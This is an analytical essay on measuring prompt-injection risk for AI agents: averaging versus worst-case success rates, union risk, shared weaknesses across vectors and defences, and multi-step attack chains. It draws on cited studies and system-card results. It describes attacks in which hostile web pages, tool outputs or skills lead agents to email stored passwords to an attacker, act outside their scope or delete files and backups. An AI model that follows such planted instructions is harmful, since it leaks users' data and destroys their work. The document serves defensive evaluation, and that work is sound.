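*MATRA*, the method used to rate the routes into OpenClaw, takes the highest likelihood among the vectors for each objective and then the lowest among the objectives. Suppose an attack must achieve two objectives, each with two vectors, and every vector succeeds independently with probability 0.5. The rule gives 0.5, but each objective succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so the attack succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.56. With only one vector per objective, the rule still gives 0.5, but the attack succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

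Van hamme and colleagues warn only of underestimates, but the single-vector case shows that the rule can also overestimate the risk. The rule takes the highest rate at an OR gate, which is a lower limit, and the lowest rate at an AND gate, which is an upper limit, so its result isn't a limit in either direction for the whole tree. It tends to be too low when an objective has many vectors and too high when an attack has many objectives. For ten vectors at 3% under a single objective, the rule gives 3% instead of 26%. For three objectives with one vector each at 50%, it gives 50% instead of 12.5%.

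The rule would be exact if any attacker who succeeded with a difficult vector also succeeded with every easier one. The success rate at an OR gate would then equal the highest rate among its vectors, and the rate at an AND gate would equal the lowest. How close real agents come to this depends on how success with one vector relates to success with the others.

An advantage of the rule is that it needs only ranked likelihoods. An analyst can say which of Low, Moderate and High is the greatest, but can't multiply them without first giving them numbers. Van hamme and colleagues also recommend considering the "full attack surface", the total exposure across all feasible vectors, because several comparable paths can create a substantial risk even if none stands out. This second view would count the sandbox in their customer-data scenario as an improvement because it closes one exit, even though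 it didn't change the score. They leave a formal way of combining likelihoods under uncertainty to future work.

### SkillTester's average and SeClaw's harmonic mean

Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Benchmarking Utility and Security of Agent Skills*, present SkillTester, a public service that rates skills for agents. Its three groups of security tests cover abnormal behaviour, permission boundaries and protection of sensitive data. Each group's score is the percentage of its tests that the skill passes, and the security score is the unweighted average of the three. SkillTester labels a score of 100 as Pass, 80 to just under 100 as Caution, and anything below 80 as Risky.

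Suppose a skill scores 100, 100 and 40 in three groups of tests. Its average is 80, so it gets the label Caution, even though it fails 60% of the tests in one group, which could be the one for sensitive data. Another skill that scores 79 in all three groups gets the label Risky. If the label depended on the lowest group score instead, the first skill would also be Risky.

This matters for skills because a malicious one may behave well except when it carries out its attack. Wang and colleagues cite an audit by the security firm Snyk that confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 public skills. A skill that only steals credentials could pass every test in the other two groups. A single failed test rules out SkillTester's top label, Pass, so averaging can't hide a failure there, but it is still a problem at the boundary between Caution and Risky. Wang and colleagues explain that the score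 measures how consistently a skill passes the tests and doesn't weight them by severity, but someone who sees only the label may not know that.

Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SeClaw*, use a different kind of average in a framework for testing agents such as OpenClaw. They combine two figures. Coverage (C) is the share of predefined security targets that at least one attack reaches. The attack success score (P) is the share of all attack samples that succeed. The overall score is their harmonic mean:

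score = 2 × C × P ÷ (C + P)

A higher score means a more vulnerable agent. The harmonic mean is never more than twice the smaller of its two inputs, so a high score requires attacks that both reach many targets and succeed often.

Suppose that in systems A and B each vector leads to a different target, and that the tester sends 100 samples to each. System A has a coverage of 1/10 and a success score of 2%, so its overall SeClaw score is 3.3%. System B has full coverage and a success score of 3%, so its overall score is 5.8%. System B is therefore worse by this measure, as it is by the mean.

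The drawback is clearer for an attack that always works against one target out of ten. If the attacker sends every sample to that target, P is 1 and C is 0.1, so the overall score is 0.18. Song and colleagues penalise narrow attacks on purpose, which is reasonable for comparing how broadly models are vulnerable. But an attacker who wants to steal one database doesn't need to reach the other nine targets.

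Coverage also depends on the length of the test. If each sample has a 3% chance of succeeding against a target, that target has a 26% chance of counting as covered after ten samples and a 95% chance after a hundred. Task selection also affects the result. During validation, SeClaw treats a task as ineffective if all the models consistently resist it. This makes sense when the aim is to tell models apart, but dropping such tasks raises the average. If a tester dropped system A's nine harmless vectors, its mean would rise from 2% to 20%. The paper defines the score but doesn't report results for any model. Song and colleagues plan to publish those later.

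### Fourteen vectors against six agents

The three summaries differ much more for the six agents that analyse financial documents in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*. The study counted an attempt as successful if the target agent acted outside its permitted scope. The success rate was 19% for text entered by a user, 28% for manipulation of the orchestrator, 31% for messages between agents and 43% for tool outputs.

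| Summary | All 14 vectors | The 7 user-input and tool-output vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 31.1% | 32.6% |
| Maximum | 48% | 48% |
| Union risk, assuming independence | 99.5% | 94.4% |
| Union risk, whatever the dependence | 48% to 100% | 48% to 100% |

The maximum, 48%, is the rate for instructions hidden in documents that one of the agents retrieves. It is the only one of the three summaries that certainly describes a real system, because the study ran every vector on three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) and reported the highest rate for each vector. The 48% may come from one model and the 44% for outside services from another. Each model's own mean is at most 31.1% and could be much lower.

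Taking the highest of three measurements also exaggerates the individual rates. If all three models had a true rate of 30% and independent results, the highest of their three measured rates, each based on 50 attempts, would average about 35%. The models date from 2024, so their rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

Most of the seven vectors in the last two categories start from an agent that the attacker has already influenced. The study's attacker controls content but not agents, so these vectors need an entry route first and belong with it under an AND gate. Suppose a poisoned document takes over one agent (48%), which then manipulates another through its responses (36%). If the study measured the 36% with the first agent already compromised, the chain succeeds with probability 0.48 × 0.36, or about 17%. Putting both rates under an OR gate would wrongly treat the second step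 as a separate way into the system.

The union risk also depends on how the analyst groups vectors. If the analyst treats each category as a single vector with its average rate, the union risk under independence is 77% instead of 99.5%. The 77% applies to an attacker who picks one vector at random from each category.

The study then adds four defences, including signed messages between agents and filters at each agent's boundary. With all four active, the category rates fall to 3.8%, 4.6%, 1.2% and 3.4%. The study reports an overall rate of 4.2%, but the average of the category rates, weighted by their number of vectors, is 3.2%. The study describes its baseline figure as this kind of weighted average. By that measure, the defences reduce the mean by about 90%. An attacker who tried all 14 vectors would still have about a 37% chance of succeeding at least once, if the vectors were independent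 and each had its category's rate.

### Where an average is the better choice

An average is much more stable than a maximum. If a tester makes 50 attempts with each of system B's ten vectors, the mean is based on 500 attempts and has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. The highest of the ten measured rates would average about 7%, more than twice the true rate of 3%, because the tester would be picking whichever vector happened to have the most successes. A tester who wants to report a maximum should therefore repeat the test on the worst vector and use the new result.

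Averages also show gradual progress. If a developer lowers nine of system B's vectors from 3% to 1% and leaves the tenth unchanged, the maximum stays at 3% but the mean falls to 1.2%.

Comparing models is another good use. In *Breaking Agent Backbones*, Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) studied how the choice of language model affects an agent's security. They tested ten applications at three levels of protection each, and for each of the resulting 30 situations they fixed everything the model would see at the moment of attack. They collected 194,331 different attacks from the public through a game, selected strong ones and ran them repeatedly against 34 models. Each model received a single vulnerability score with a range of uncertainty.

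Because every model faces the same attacks, the average score can be used to compare models. Bazinska and colleagues used it to find that models were more secure when they reasoned before answering, and that larger models were not consistently more secure than smaller ones. But the score depends on which situations are tested, and a different mix could change the ranking. Some of the situations may matter little to an owner whose agent never runs code. The tests also cover only single model calls, so the score doesn't account for any defenses in the surrounding program.

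Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should choose openly between the mean and the worst result instead of using the mean by default. They describe a family of averages that sort the results and weight each one by its rank. A "pessimism" setting moves the weight from the best result to the worst, with the ordinary mean in the middle. The earlier mixture of informed and random attackers is one such average, with weights determined by the share of informed attackers. Gilda and Gilda recommend the worst result as the default for safety-critical uses.

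Averaging results and taking the worst one can favor different models. When 54 models were ranked on HELM Lite, a public leaderboard of ten ability tests, the top five by mean score and the top five by lowest score had no model in common, although the two full rankings were strongly correlated. None of the tests measures security, and the lowest score was consistently on translation. HELM Lite scores translation by how closely the output matches a reference text, and even good systems score low on that scale. Ranking by lowest score therefore largely meant ranking by translation. The worst result can be identified only if the results share a scale, and attack success rates share one only when testers count the same thing.

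### Adding severity

A success rate also doesn't measure how much harm an attack does. In its *Technical Blog* in 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) described trying to make an agent running on a 2024 Claude model carry out five malicious tasks. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. One task was to send a harmless email to a stranger. Another was to send the user's five largest files to a stranger, delete the originals and demand a ransom. Stealing the files had a low success rate, but CAISI argues that the consequences are serious enough for owners to defend against it anyway. Attacks that made the agent run a malicious script succeeded often and were also serious, because the script could enable many other attacks.

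One way to include severity is to multiply each attack's success rate by the damage it would do, which gives the expected damage per attempt. Suppose, with invented figures, a nuisance email succeeds 80% of the time and costs the owner $10, while a ransom attack succeeds 10% of the time and costs $50,000. The mean success rate is 45%. A defence that halves the first rate lowers the mean to 25% but reduces the expected damage by only $4. Halving the second rate lowers the mean only to 42.5% but reduces the expected damage by $2,500.

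If an attacker tries both attacks, the expected total damage is the sum of the expected damage from each. Unlike the calculation of union risk, this doesn't require assuming that the attacks are independent. It does require that the damages add up, and two vectors that leak the same customer list don't do twice the damage of one.

The weights are harder to obtain than the success rates, and sometimes there is no common unit for severity. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) considers attackers who want to take over a data-analysis agent, mislead its analysis or waste its computing resources. It reports an attack success rate for each goal but measures severity differently for each. The measures are how far a takeover spreads beyond the agent, the size of the error in the analysis, and the increase in resource use. An owner could convert these into money, but two owners might reasonably disagree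 about the cost of a wrong analysis. Reporting success rates and severities separately lets each owner apply their own weights.

*Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) describes two other proposals. One grades successful attacks by how far they got, and the other records how long an attack takes to have an effect. The paper also points out that a success rate doesn't show why attacks failed. The model may have recognised the malicious text, or the program around it may have blocked the action. The difference matters to an owner who plans to replace the model but keep the program.

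### When success rates are comparable

All these summaries are meaningful only if the rates count the same kind of event, and published rates often don't. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 security evaluations of multi-agent systems. Thirteen calculated an attack success rate, but they used different units and conditions for success. A rate of 60% in one benchmark may therefore measure a different event from 60% in another. Yang and colleagues conclude that such rates can't be compared, ranked or combined unless their definitions match.

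The same test results can give very different figures depending on the measure used. *DUMA-Bench* (2026) reports the share of test episodes in which an attack succeeds, and also estimates the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k trials. If an agent passes 8 of 10 trials of a task, its pass rate is 80%. The estimated chance that it passes three trials out of three is the number of ways to choose 3 of the 8 passes divided by the number of ways to choose 3 of the 10 trials, which is 56 ÷ 120, or about 47%. If two agents had these same results but were scored by different measures, a reader who saw only the scores might think the agent with 80% was safer.

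*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of mismatch in research on jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. One published comparison gave a new method a success rate of 89% and an older one 31%. The new method's rate came from generating 392 responses to each harmful request and using a scoring model to pick the most promising one. The older method's rate came from a single response to each request. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will be harmful. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the new method is better.

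Chouldechova and colleagues then ran their own experiment with two Llama 2 models and 100 harmful requests. They varied the settings that control how random a model's responses are, and generated 49 responses to each request under each setting. The average success rate of a single response stayed at around 20%, except at the highest randomness. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose as randomness increased. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests, but raised it for many others from almost zero to slightly above zero.

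An average success rate doesn't show how many requests are likely to succeed after repeated tries. If one of ten requests succeeds 20% of the time and the other nine never do, the average is 2%, and after 49 tries of each, only that one request, or 10% of the total, is likely to have succeeded. If all ten succeed 2% of the time, the average is the same, but each has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 49 tries.

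Chouldechova and colleagues require two things for a fair comparison of attack success rates: the rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each test must measure its quantity accurately. Even with matching definitions, the rates may not be comparable if the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded, makes different errors on different systems. In one of their examples, the true success rate is 50% on both systems and the judge is right in 80% of cases on each. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more real successes on the first system and counts more failures as successes on the second.

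Such errors are particularly serious for the union risk because they accumulate over the vectors. Suppose no attack works on a system, but the judge wrongly counts 3% of failed attempts as successes. The tester would expect to measure about 3% on each of ten vectors, the same as for system B, and would calculate a union risk of about 26%. Checking the recorded successes by hand would reveal the error.

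## What if the failures are not independent?

System B, the agent with ten vectors that each work 3% of the time, has a union risk of 26% only if the vectors succeed independently of each other. An agent's vectors often share an underlying weakness, called a common cause, that makes several of them succeed together. A common cause lowers the risk at an OR gate, where the attacker needs only one vector, and raises it at an AND gate, where the attacker must succeed at every step.

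### Ten vectors with a shared weakness

Suppose 1,000 attackers each try all ten of system B's vectors once. Twenty of them (2%) know a technique that exploits a weakness in the model itself and therefore works on every vector. Each vector still succeeds for 30 attackers in total (3%), so it must also succeed for 10 of the 980 who don't know the technique, a rate of 10 ÷ 980 = 1.02%.

If the vectors are independent for those 980 attackers, each attacker fails on all ten with probability 0.9898¹⁰, or about 90%, so about 96 of them succeed at least once. Adding the 20 who always succeed gives 116 out of 1,000, so the union risk is about 12% instead of 26%.

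In general, let p be the success rate of each vector, and c the probability of a shared weakness that makes all n vectors succeed. Without the weakness, each vector succeeds at the rate r = (p − c) ÷ (1 − c), and the union risk is:

OR = 1 − (1 − c) × (1 − r)ⁿ

The formula also applies if c is the owner's estimate of the chance that the model has an undiscovered flaw.

The risk falls because the same number of successes is spread over fewer attackers. Ten routes that each work for 30 attackers produce 300 successes in either case. If the routes are independent, 263 different attackers succeed by at least one. With the shared weakness, 20 attackers can use all ten routes and account for 200 of the 300 successes. The owner benefits because fewer attackers succeed, but closing one route doesn't stop those 20.

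### Two defences with a shared weakness

Now suppose an attack has to get past two defences, such as a filter on incoming text and a check on outgoing messages, and each misses 10% of attacks. If the misses are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. But if a shared weakness defeats both defences in 5% of cases, each of them misses (0.10 − 0.05) ÷ 0.95 = 5.26% of the remaining attacks. The share that gets past both is:

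AND = c + (1 − c) × r² = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526² ≈ 0.053

Of 1,000 attacks, 50 get through because of the shared weakness and about 3 because both defences happen to miss them separately. An owner who assumed the defences fail independently would expect 10 to get through instead of about 53.

The next table shows how both results change with the share of each individual rate that comes from the common cause.

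| Share due to the common cause | At least one of ten vectors works (3% each) | Attack gets past both defences (10% each) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3% | 1.0% |
| One third | 19.3% | 3.8% |
| Half | 15.5% | 5.3% |
| Two thirds | 11.6% | 6.8% |
| All | 3.0% | 10.0% |

Leaves that appear in several branches of an attack tree cause the same two errors. Adding more defences doesn't help much if they have the same weakness. A third defence that also misses 10% of attacks would lower the share that gets past all of them only from 5.3% to 5.0%, whereas with independent defences it would lower that share from 1% to 0.1%.

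The owner can check for a shared weakness by testing the second defence only on attacks that got past the first. In this example, the second defence would miss 53% of them instead of 10%.

A common cause can also affect many agents at once. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes an imaginary company that runs the same agent, with the same add-on, on developers' laptops, build servers and cloud accounts. A dormant instruction in the add-on could make all of these agents delete files on the same day. Backups would normally limit the damage, but if the agents can also alter the backups, the same instruction could make them unusable.

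### Evidence that vectors share causes

The same model reads an agent's email, web pages and tool outputs, so a weakness in how the model handles instructions can make all three routes vulnerable. Attacks that carry over from one setting to another are evidence of such a weakness.

Many attacks carried over in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the competition's 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and that 8,648 attempts succeeded. In each scenario, the attacker controlled part of one outside source, such as an email, a code file or a web page. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply to the user.

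Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had an easier task than a real attacker because they could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for.

Dziemian and colleagues then searched the successful attacks for near-copies. They used a language model to turn each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, linked attacks with very similar numbers, and kept the groups that covered at least three scenarios. The largest group contained 63 attacks, all written by one participant. Together, these attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

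A single template with small changes could therefore break about half of the scenarios. The 20 attackers in the calculation for system B know this kind of technique. But the group contains only successful attacks, so it doesn't show how often the template failed, and an analyst can't use it to estimate c. The scenarios also represent different agents, not different routes into the same agent.

Attacks carried over between models too. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. The 44 that had worked against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models. Attacks that had worked against the much weaker Qwen3 VL never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5.

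This matters to an owner who uses one model to check another. Suppose the same text has to fool both Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were fooled at rates of 0.5% and 8.5% in the competition. If the failures were independent, the chance of fooling both would be 0.5% × 8.5% = 0.04%. If 44% to 81% of the attacks that fool Claude also fool Gemini, the chance is between 0.2% and 0.4%, or about five to ten times as high. The competition tested the models as agents, not as checks on each other, so this calculation shows only how large the effect could be. Participants could also adapt an attack that worked on one model to another, which may have raised the transfer rates.

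### Where vectors differ

Attacks through different vectors can succeed separately even when the same model is behind every vector. In the competition, the most effective strategies for tool use, coding and graphical computer use were mostly different, with only one in common. If attackers' techniques are so specialised that success with one vector makes success with the others less likely, system B's union risk can exceed 26%, but it can't exceed 30% whatever the dependence.

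*Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, 2026) found a much sharper difference within one model. DeepSeek Chat v3 followed hostile instructions in all 8 runs when they came from a tool's output, but in none of 24 runs when they were already in its memory. A tester who tried only one of these routes would have concluded that the model was either completely safe or completely unsafe.

These runs are not independent either. Wang set the models' randomness to zero, so a model tends to give the same answer to the same text. Eight successes in eight runs may therefore be only slightly stronger evidence than one success in one run.

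Wang also tested three defences, separately and together. One put tags around outside text, one screened the agent's requests to tools, and one searched for suspicious words in whatever the agent saved to memory. Wang attacked two models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek Chat v3, through tool outputs and through text that one agent saved for another. Every attack succeeded, even with all three defences active.

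Wang attributes the failures to each defence watching a channel the attack did not use. If an owner had tested each defence only on its own channel and found that it missed 10% of attacks, multiplying the three miss rates would give 0.1%, but the actual miss rate for these attacks was 100%. The explanation is incomplete, though, because in the relayed attacks an agent did write the hostile text to memory, where the third defence should have checked it.

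### Thousands of copies of one attack

Common causes also make a set of test attacks less informative than the same number of independent attacks. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 attacks and 10% of them work. If the attacks are independent, the standard error of that rate is about 1 percentage point. But if the attacks are ten techniques in 100 wordings each, and all the wordings of a technique succeed or fail together, the tester has only ten independent results and the standard error is 9.5 points.

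Real collections are probably somewhere in between. If results for two wordings of the same technique have a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,000 attacks give as much information as about 1,000 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.1) ≈ 92 independent ones. The Arena's organisers removed exact duplicates, but they still counted an attack with one changed character as new.

Automated attack tools are particularly likely to repeat themselves, because developers usually reward them for each success. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, point out that a success rate measures how often a target breaks but not in how many different ways. In a comparison they cite, a search method that kept reusing what had worked succeeded in 45.5% of attempts and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities. Another method that kept trying new things succeeded in 40.0% of attempts and found 81.

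Repetition can also make a target look safer than it is. In another test they cite, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood the attacker in 60% of scenarios when the attacker could choose any technique, but in only 36% when it had to use one particular technique throughout. The unrestricted attacker could have used that technique too, but evidently didn't explore it fully.

Damianakis and Psounis's tool, AutoPI, works through a published list of 34 techniques, divided into 132 variants. For each scenario, a language model writes one attack per variant, then uses feedback from a second model to revise the attacks that fail. On the AgentDojo benchmark, AutoPI found a working attack for more than 90% of the techniques against the model Qwen3.6-35B. None of the other tools they tried exceeded 65%. They measured coverage with the same list that guides their tool's search, which gives AutoPI an advantage. The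 experiments also used only one variant at a time, so they didn't test techniques that work only in combination.

Developers use successful attacks to train models to resist them, but repetitive examples can weaken this training. In a study that Damianakis and Psounis cite, the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7% after researchers added attacks based on two templates to a model's training.

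In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reports that researchers from Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH universities compared two attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, by running them against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 tasks. They then retrained the model on each tool's successful attacks and tested the two resulting versions with three attacks that neither had seen.

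| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 560 tasks broken | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Tasks broken after retraining, for the worst of the three new attacks | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

The larger collection produced the weaker model. The researchers attribute this at least partly to repetition, since a tool tends to reuse a trick that works. Both tools reward variety, but they measure it in wording, and RL-Hammer could satisfy its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

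The difference between 19 and 11 tasks out of 40 could still be due to chance, since it is 20 percentage points with a standard error of about 11. The larger collection also did worse in only three of the four set-ups the researchers tried. The comparison therefore gives some support to the explanation but doesn't settle it.

The same researchers built PIPETTE, which gives the attack tool an extra reward for using a new technique. On models trained with PIPETTE, attackers who kept rewriting their text for about 250 tries broke at most 10% of the same 40 tasks. Zorz notes that PIPETTE also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request, so the variety of attacks may explain only part of the improvement.

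### Multiplying steps in sequence

Many attacks on agents have several steps, each of which depends on the one before. *Bridging AI and Software Security* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) gives the success rate of such a chain as the product of each step's chance of success, given that the earlier steps have succeeded.

Success rates measured separately for each step usually can't serve as these factors. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 10% of the time. If every attacker tries each step separately, the average success rate per step is 50%, and multiplying the rates for three steps gives 12.5%. But the skilled attackers complete all three steps 0.9³ = 72.9% of the time and the others almost never do, so the true average for completing all three is about 36.5%.

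The correct factors in this example are 50%, 82% and 89%. They rise because most of the attackers who get past the first step are skilled. Skill is a common cause here, just as a shared weakness is for two defences.

The first step can also determine the rest almost completely. In one of Wang's tests, an agent read a hostile web page and saved a summary for a second agent. With GPT-5-mini in both roles, the hostile instruction got into the summary in 3 of 20 runs. The second agent then read it and followed it in all three, so 15% of all runs reached each stage:

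| Stage | Share of all runs | Share of runs that reached the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| The first agent saves the instruction | 15% | 15% |
| The second agent reads it | 15% | 100% |
| The second agent follows it | 15% | 100% |

Multiplying the rates in the middle column gives 0.3%, while multiplying the conditional rates in the right-hand column gives 15%, the share of runs in which the attack succeeded. The sample is too small to show that the later steps always succeed, but multiplying the middle column would still be a mistake with more runs.

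Across 3,250 test scenarios, Gasmi and colleagues found that multi-step attacks succeeded between 91% and 96% of the time. A product of probabilities can't exceed its smallest factor, so each step must have succeeded at least 91% of the time once the previous ones had. The average for all kinds of attack was 73.5% on agents that used function calling, a common way to connect a model to tools. An analyst who multiplied that rate across four steps would have estimated a 29% success rate for the whole chain.

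Conditional rates can also be lower than separate ones. For example, if the first step sets off an alarm, the owner may disconnect the tool that the second step requires. An analyst can't tell the direction of the error from separate rates.

### A product of 0.084 and a test result of 0.60

A large error of this kind may explain a discrepancy in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), a study of when a model becomes dangerous enough to require extra safeguards. The study covers attacks that people make with AI, not attacks on agents, but it estimates the success rate of one attack both from its phases and from tests of the whole attack.

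For an attacker who takes over a company's network, the study lists eight phases, from reconnaissance to the final impact. Multiplying their success rates gives:

1.00 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.084

The other estimate comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts, a rate of 0.60, which is about seven times the product.

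Anterola and colleagues define each phase's rate as conditional on the earlier phases, so the formula isn't the problem. But they took the values from an earlier study of ransomware attacks on smaller companies, where the most difficult phases differ from those in the simulation. The two hardest phases in the simulation were moving between computers and getting data out. When they varied the rates for these two, the product ranged only from 0.05 to 0.12. The simulation also fixes the attacker's way into the network. Setting that phase's rate to 1 raises the product to 0.14, which is still far below 0.60.

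Part of the difference could come from the small number of attempts. With 6 successes out of 10, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 88%, which excludes 8.4%. But an earlier evaluation of the same model had only 3 successes out of 10, and the interval for that result starts at about 7%, so it includes 8.4%.

Moderate errors in each phase can also compound into a large one. The seven phases with rates below 1 have a geometric mean of about 70%. If that mean were 93%, the product would be 60%. An expert could easily be wrong by those 23 percentage points about a single phase.

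Anterola and colleagues leave the discrepancy open and use 0.60 in their estimates of harm. That is the better choice for this simulated network, because the test measured the whole attack under one set of conditions. The rate against a real company with active defenders may be different.

### Evidence for every step is not evidence for the path

The same problem arises when the evidence for each step is a demonstration and not a success rate. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* grades the evidence for each step of an attack:

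- **Level A:** researchers built the attack step in a controlled experiment.
- **Level B:** a real product or released model shows the behaviour, without proof of malicious intent.
- **Level C:** the step happened in a confirmed incident outside the laboratory.
- **Level D:** someone has proposed the step, but nobody has observed it.

Its evidence-composition rule is that a path doesn't inherit the grades of its steps. Suppose one real incident involved a malicious add-on and another involved an agent that deleted files. Both steps have Level C evidence, but an attack in which an add-on makes an agent delete files doesn't reach Level C until somebody observes the whole sequence. Evidence for every step shows that each one is feasible, but not that the steps have worked together or that their success rates stay the same when an attacker combines them.

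The paper applies the rule to its main scenario, in which a dormant instruction spreads to many agents and a later message makes them destroy data and backups. Researchers have demonstrated every kind of step this requires, and parts of the sequence have occurred in real incidents. The paper found no public record of the full sequence up to 5 August 2026. It therefore treats the scenario as credible, but gives no probability because the available studies use incompatible scales and environments.

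Wang's tests show how an attack path can fail even when every step has worked in some test. GPT-4o-mini saved the hostile instruction for a second agent in 8 of 8 runs, and the second agent followed it each time. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 left it out of the summary in all 40 of their runs. The successes with GPT-4o-mini would therefore be poor evidence that the attack works in a system where one of these Claude models writes the summaries.

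The order of the models may matter too. In a small pilot with three runs for each combination, Wang found signs that Claude models were less resistant when another model had already saved the instruction and they only had to read it. If that result holds up, an analyst can't use one success rate for a model at every position in a chain.

### Skills that pass a scanner one at a time

An owner can also reach the wrong conclusion by checking that each part of an agent is safe. In *CompoSkill*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied agents with popular skills from the ClawHub marketplace, all of which had passed its security checks. In their attacks, text from outside asks for what sounds like an ordinary business task, and the agent chooses the skills to carry it out.

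In one example, an agent checking a system before a software release reads a web page that contains a hidden request for an audit report. One skill reads configuration files that contain database passwords, a second formats them as a report, and a third emails the report to the attacker. Each skill works as described. The leak requires all three, so it is an AND gate, and a scanner that examines each skill separately finds nothing to flag.

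Liu and colleagues created 380 tasks for 76 job roles, covering five kinds of harm, and tested four models on them in OpenClaw and a similar program, Nanobot. An agent completed the intended chain of skills in up to 83.3% of tasks when the attacker knew which skills were installed, and in up to 80.6% when the attacker knew only the user's job. Completing the chain didn't always cause the harm. Attackers who knew only the job succeeded on OpenClaw in 12.1% of tasks with GPT-5.4 and 45.8% with DeepSeek-V4, averaged over the five kinds of harm.

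In one test without a scanner, agents formed the chain in 63.2% of tasks. When Liu and colleagues removed every skill flagged by one of three security scanners, the rate fell, but only to between 31.6% and 40.8%, depending on the scanner. The scanners therefore flagged some skills that the marketplace had approved, so whether a skill counts as safe by itself depends partly on which check is used.

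Checking combinations of skills takes much more work than checking single skills. An agent with 15 skills can use three different ones in 15 × 14 × 13 = 2,730 sequences. Most of these would be harmless or make no sense, so an analyst could start with those in which one skill reads private data and a later one can send it out.

Chain length also affected the results in a way that fixed success rates can't explain. With DeepSeek-V4 on Nanobot, attacks succeeded 35.2% of the time on average when they used two skills and 55.4% when they used three. If each step had a fixed rate, adding a step could never raise the product, because no factor can exceed 1. Liu and colleagues suggest that the middle skill makes the transfer look like routine work, for example by turning passwords into a report before the agent sends them. The extra step would then raise the chance that the last one succeeds. Longer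 chains did worse, at 37.8% for four skills and 21.8% for six, since each further step gave the agent another chance to fail or lose track of the task.

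## What do published test results show by surface and number of attempts?

Some developers publish attack success rates that an owner could use as leaf values in an attack tree. Anthropic releases a system card, a long report on pre-release tests, with each new model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, gives prompt injection results for four surfaces, or kinds of environment an agent works in: coding, tool use, graphical computer use (the agent looks at a screen and clicks) and web browsing. The results also show how the rates change with more attempts and with extra safeguards. Fable 5.1's successor came out on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

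### Reweighting the average for a particular agent

The first set of results comes from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks taken from public competitions such as the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Gray Swan chose attacks that had transferred well between models. The attacks are fixed, so every model is tested on the same texts. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts.

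| Attempts | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 4.9% |
| 15 | 1.0% | 4.8% | 6.5% |

Fable 5.1's rate of 1.0% within 15 attempts is an average over three surfaces. The rate was 4.1% for graphical computer use, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use. The average comes to 1.0% if graphical computer use has about a fifth of the weight, which would be seven to nine of the 37 scenarios if each counts equally.

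An owner can replace those weights with the share of attacks that the agent is likely to meet on each surface:

rate = 4.1% × screen share + 0.3% × coding share + 0.0% × tool share

For an agent that only uses a screen, the rate is 4.1%, four times the published average. For an agent that faces half its attacks on a screen and half in code, the rate is 2.2%.

An attacker who can choose the surface will attack through the screen. If an agent works on all three surfaces and the attacker makes 15 attempts on each, the risk is between 4.1% and 4.4%, according to the limits for an OR gate.

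The 4.1% is uncertain because it depends on very few events. Gray Swan recorded only five successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in 7,124 runs, and most of those successes were in graphical computer use. One success more or fewer on that surface would change the rate there by about one percentage point.

Leaving out a surface can change the average more than improving the model. In its comparison, Gray Swan did not test Qwen 3.8 on the screen scenarios. If it had also left them out for Fable 5.1, Fable's 15-attempt rate would have been at most 0.3%.

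### The formula for repeated attempts

The calculation for union risk also works for repeated attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

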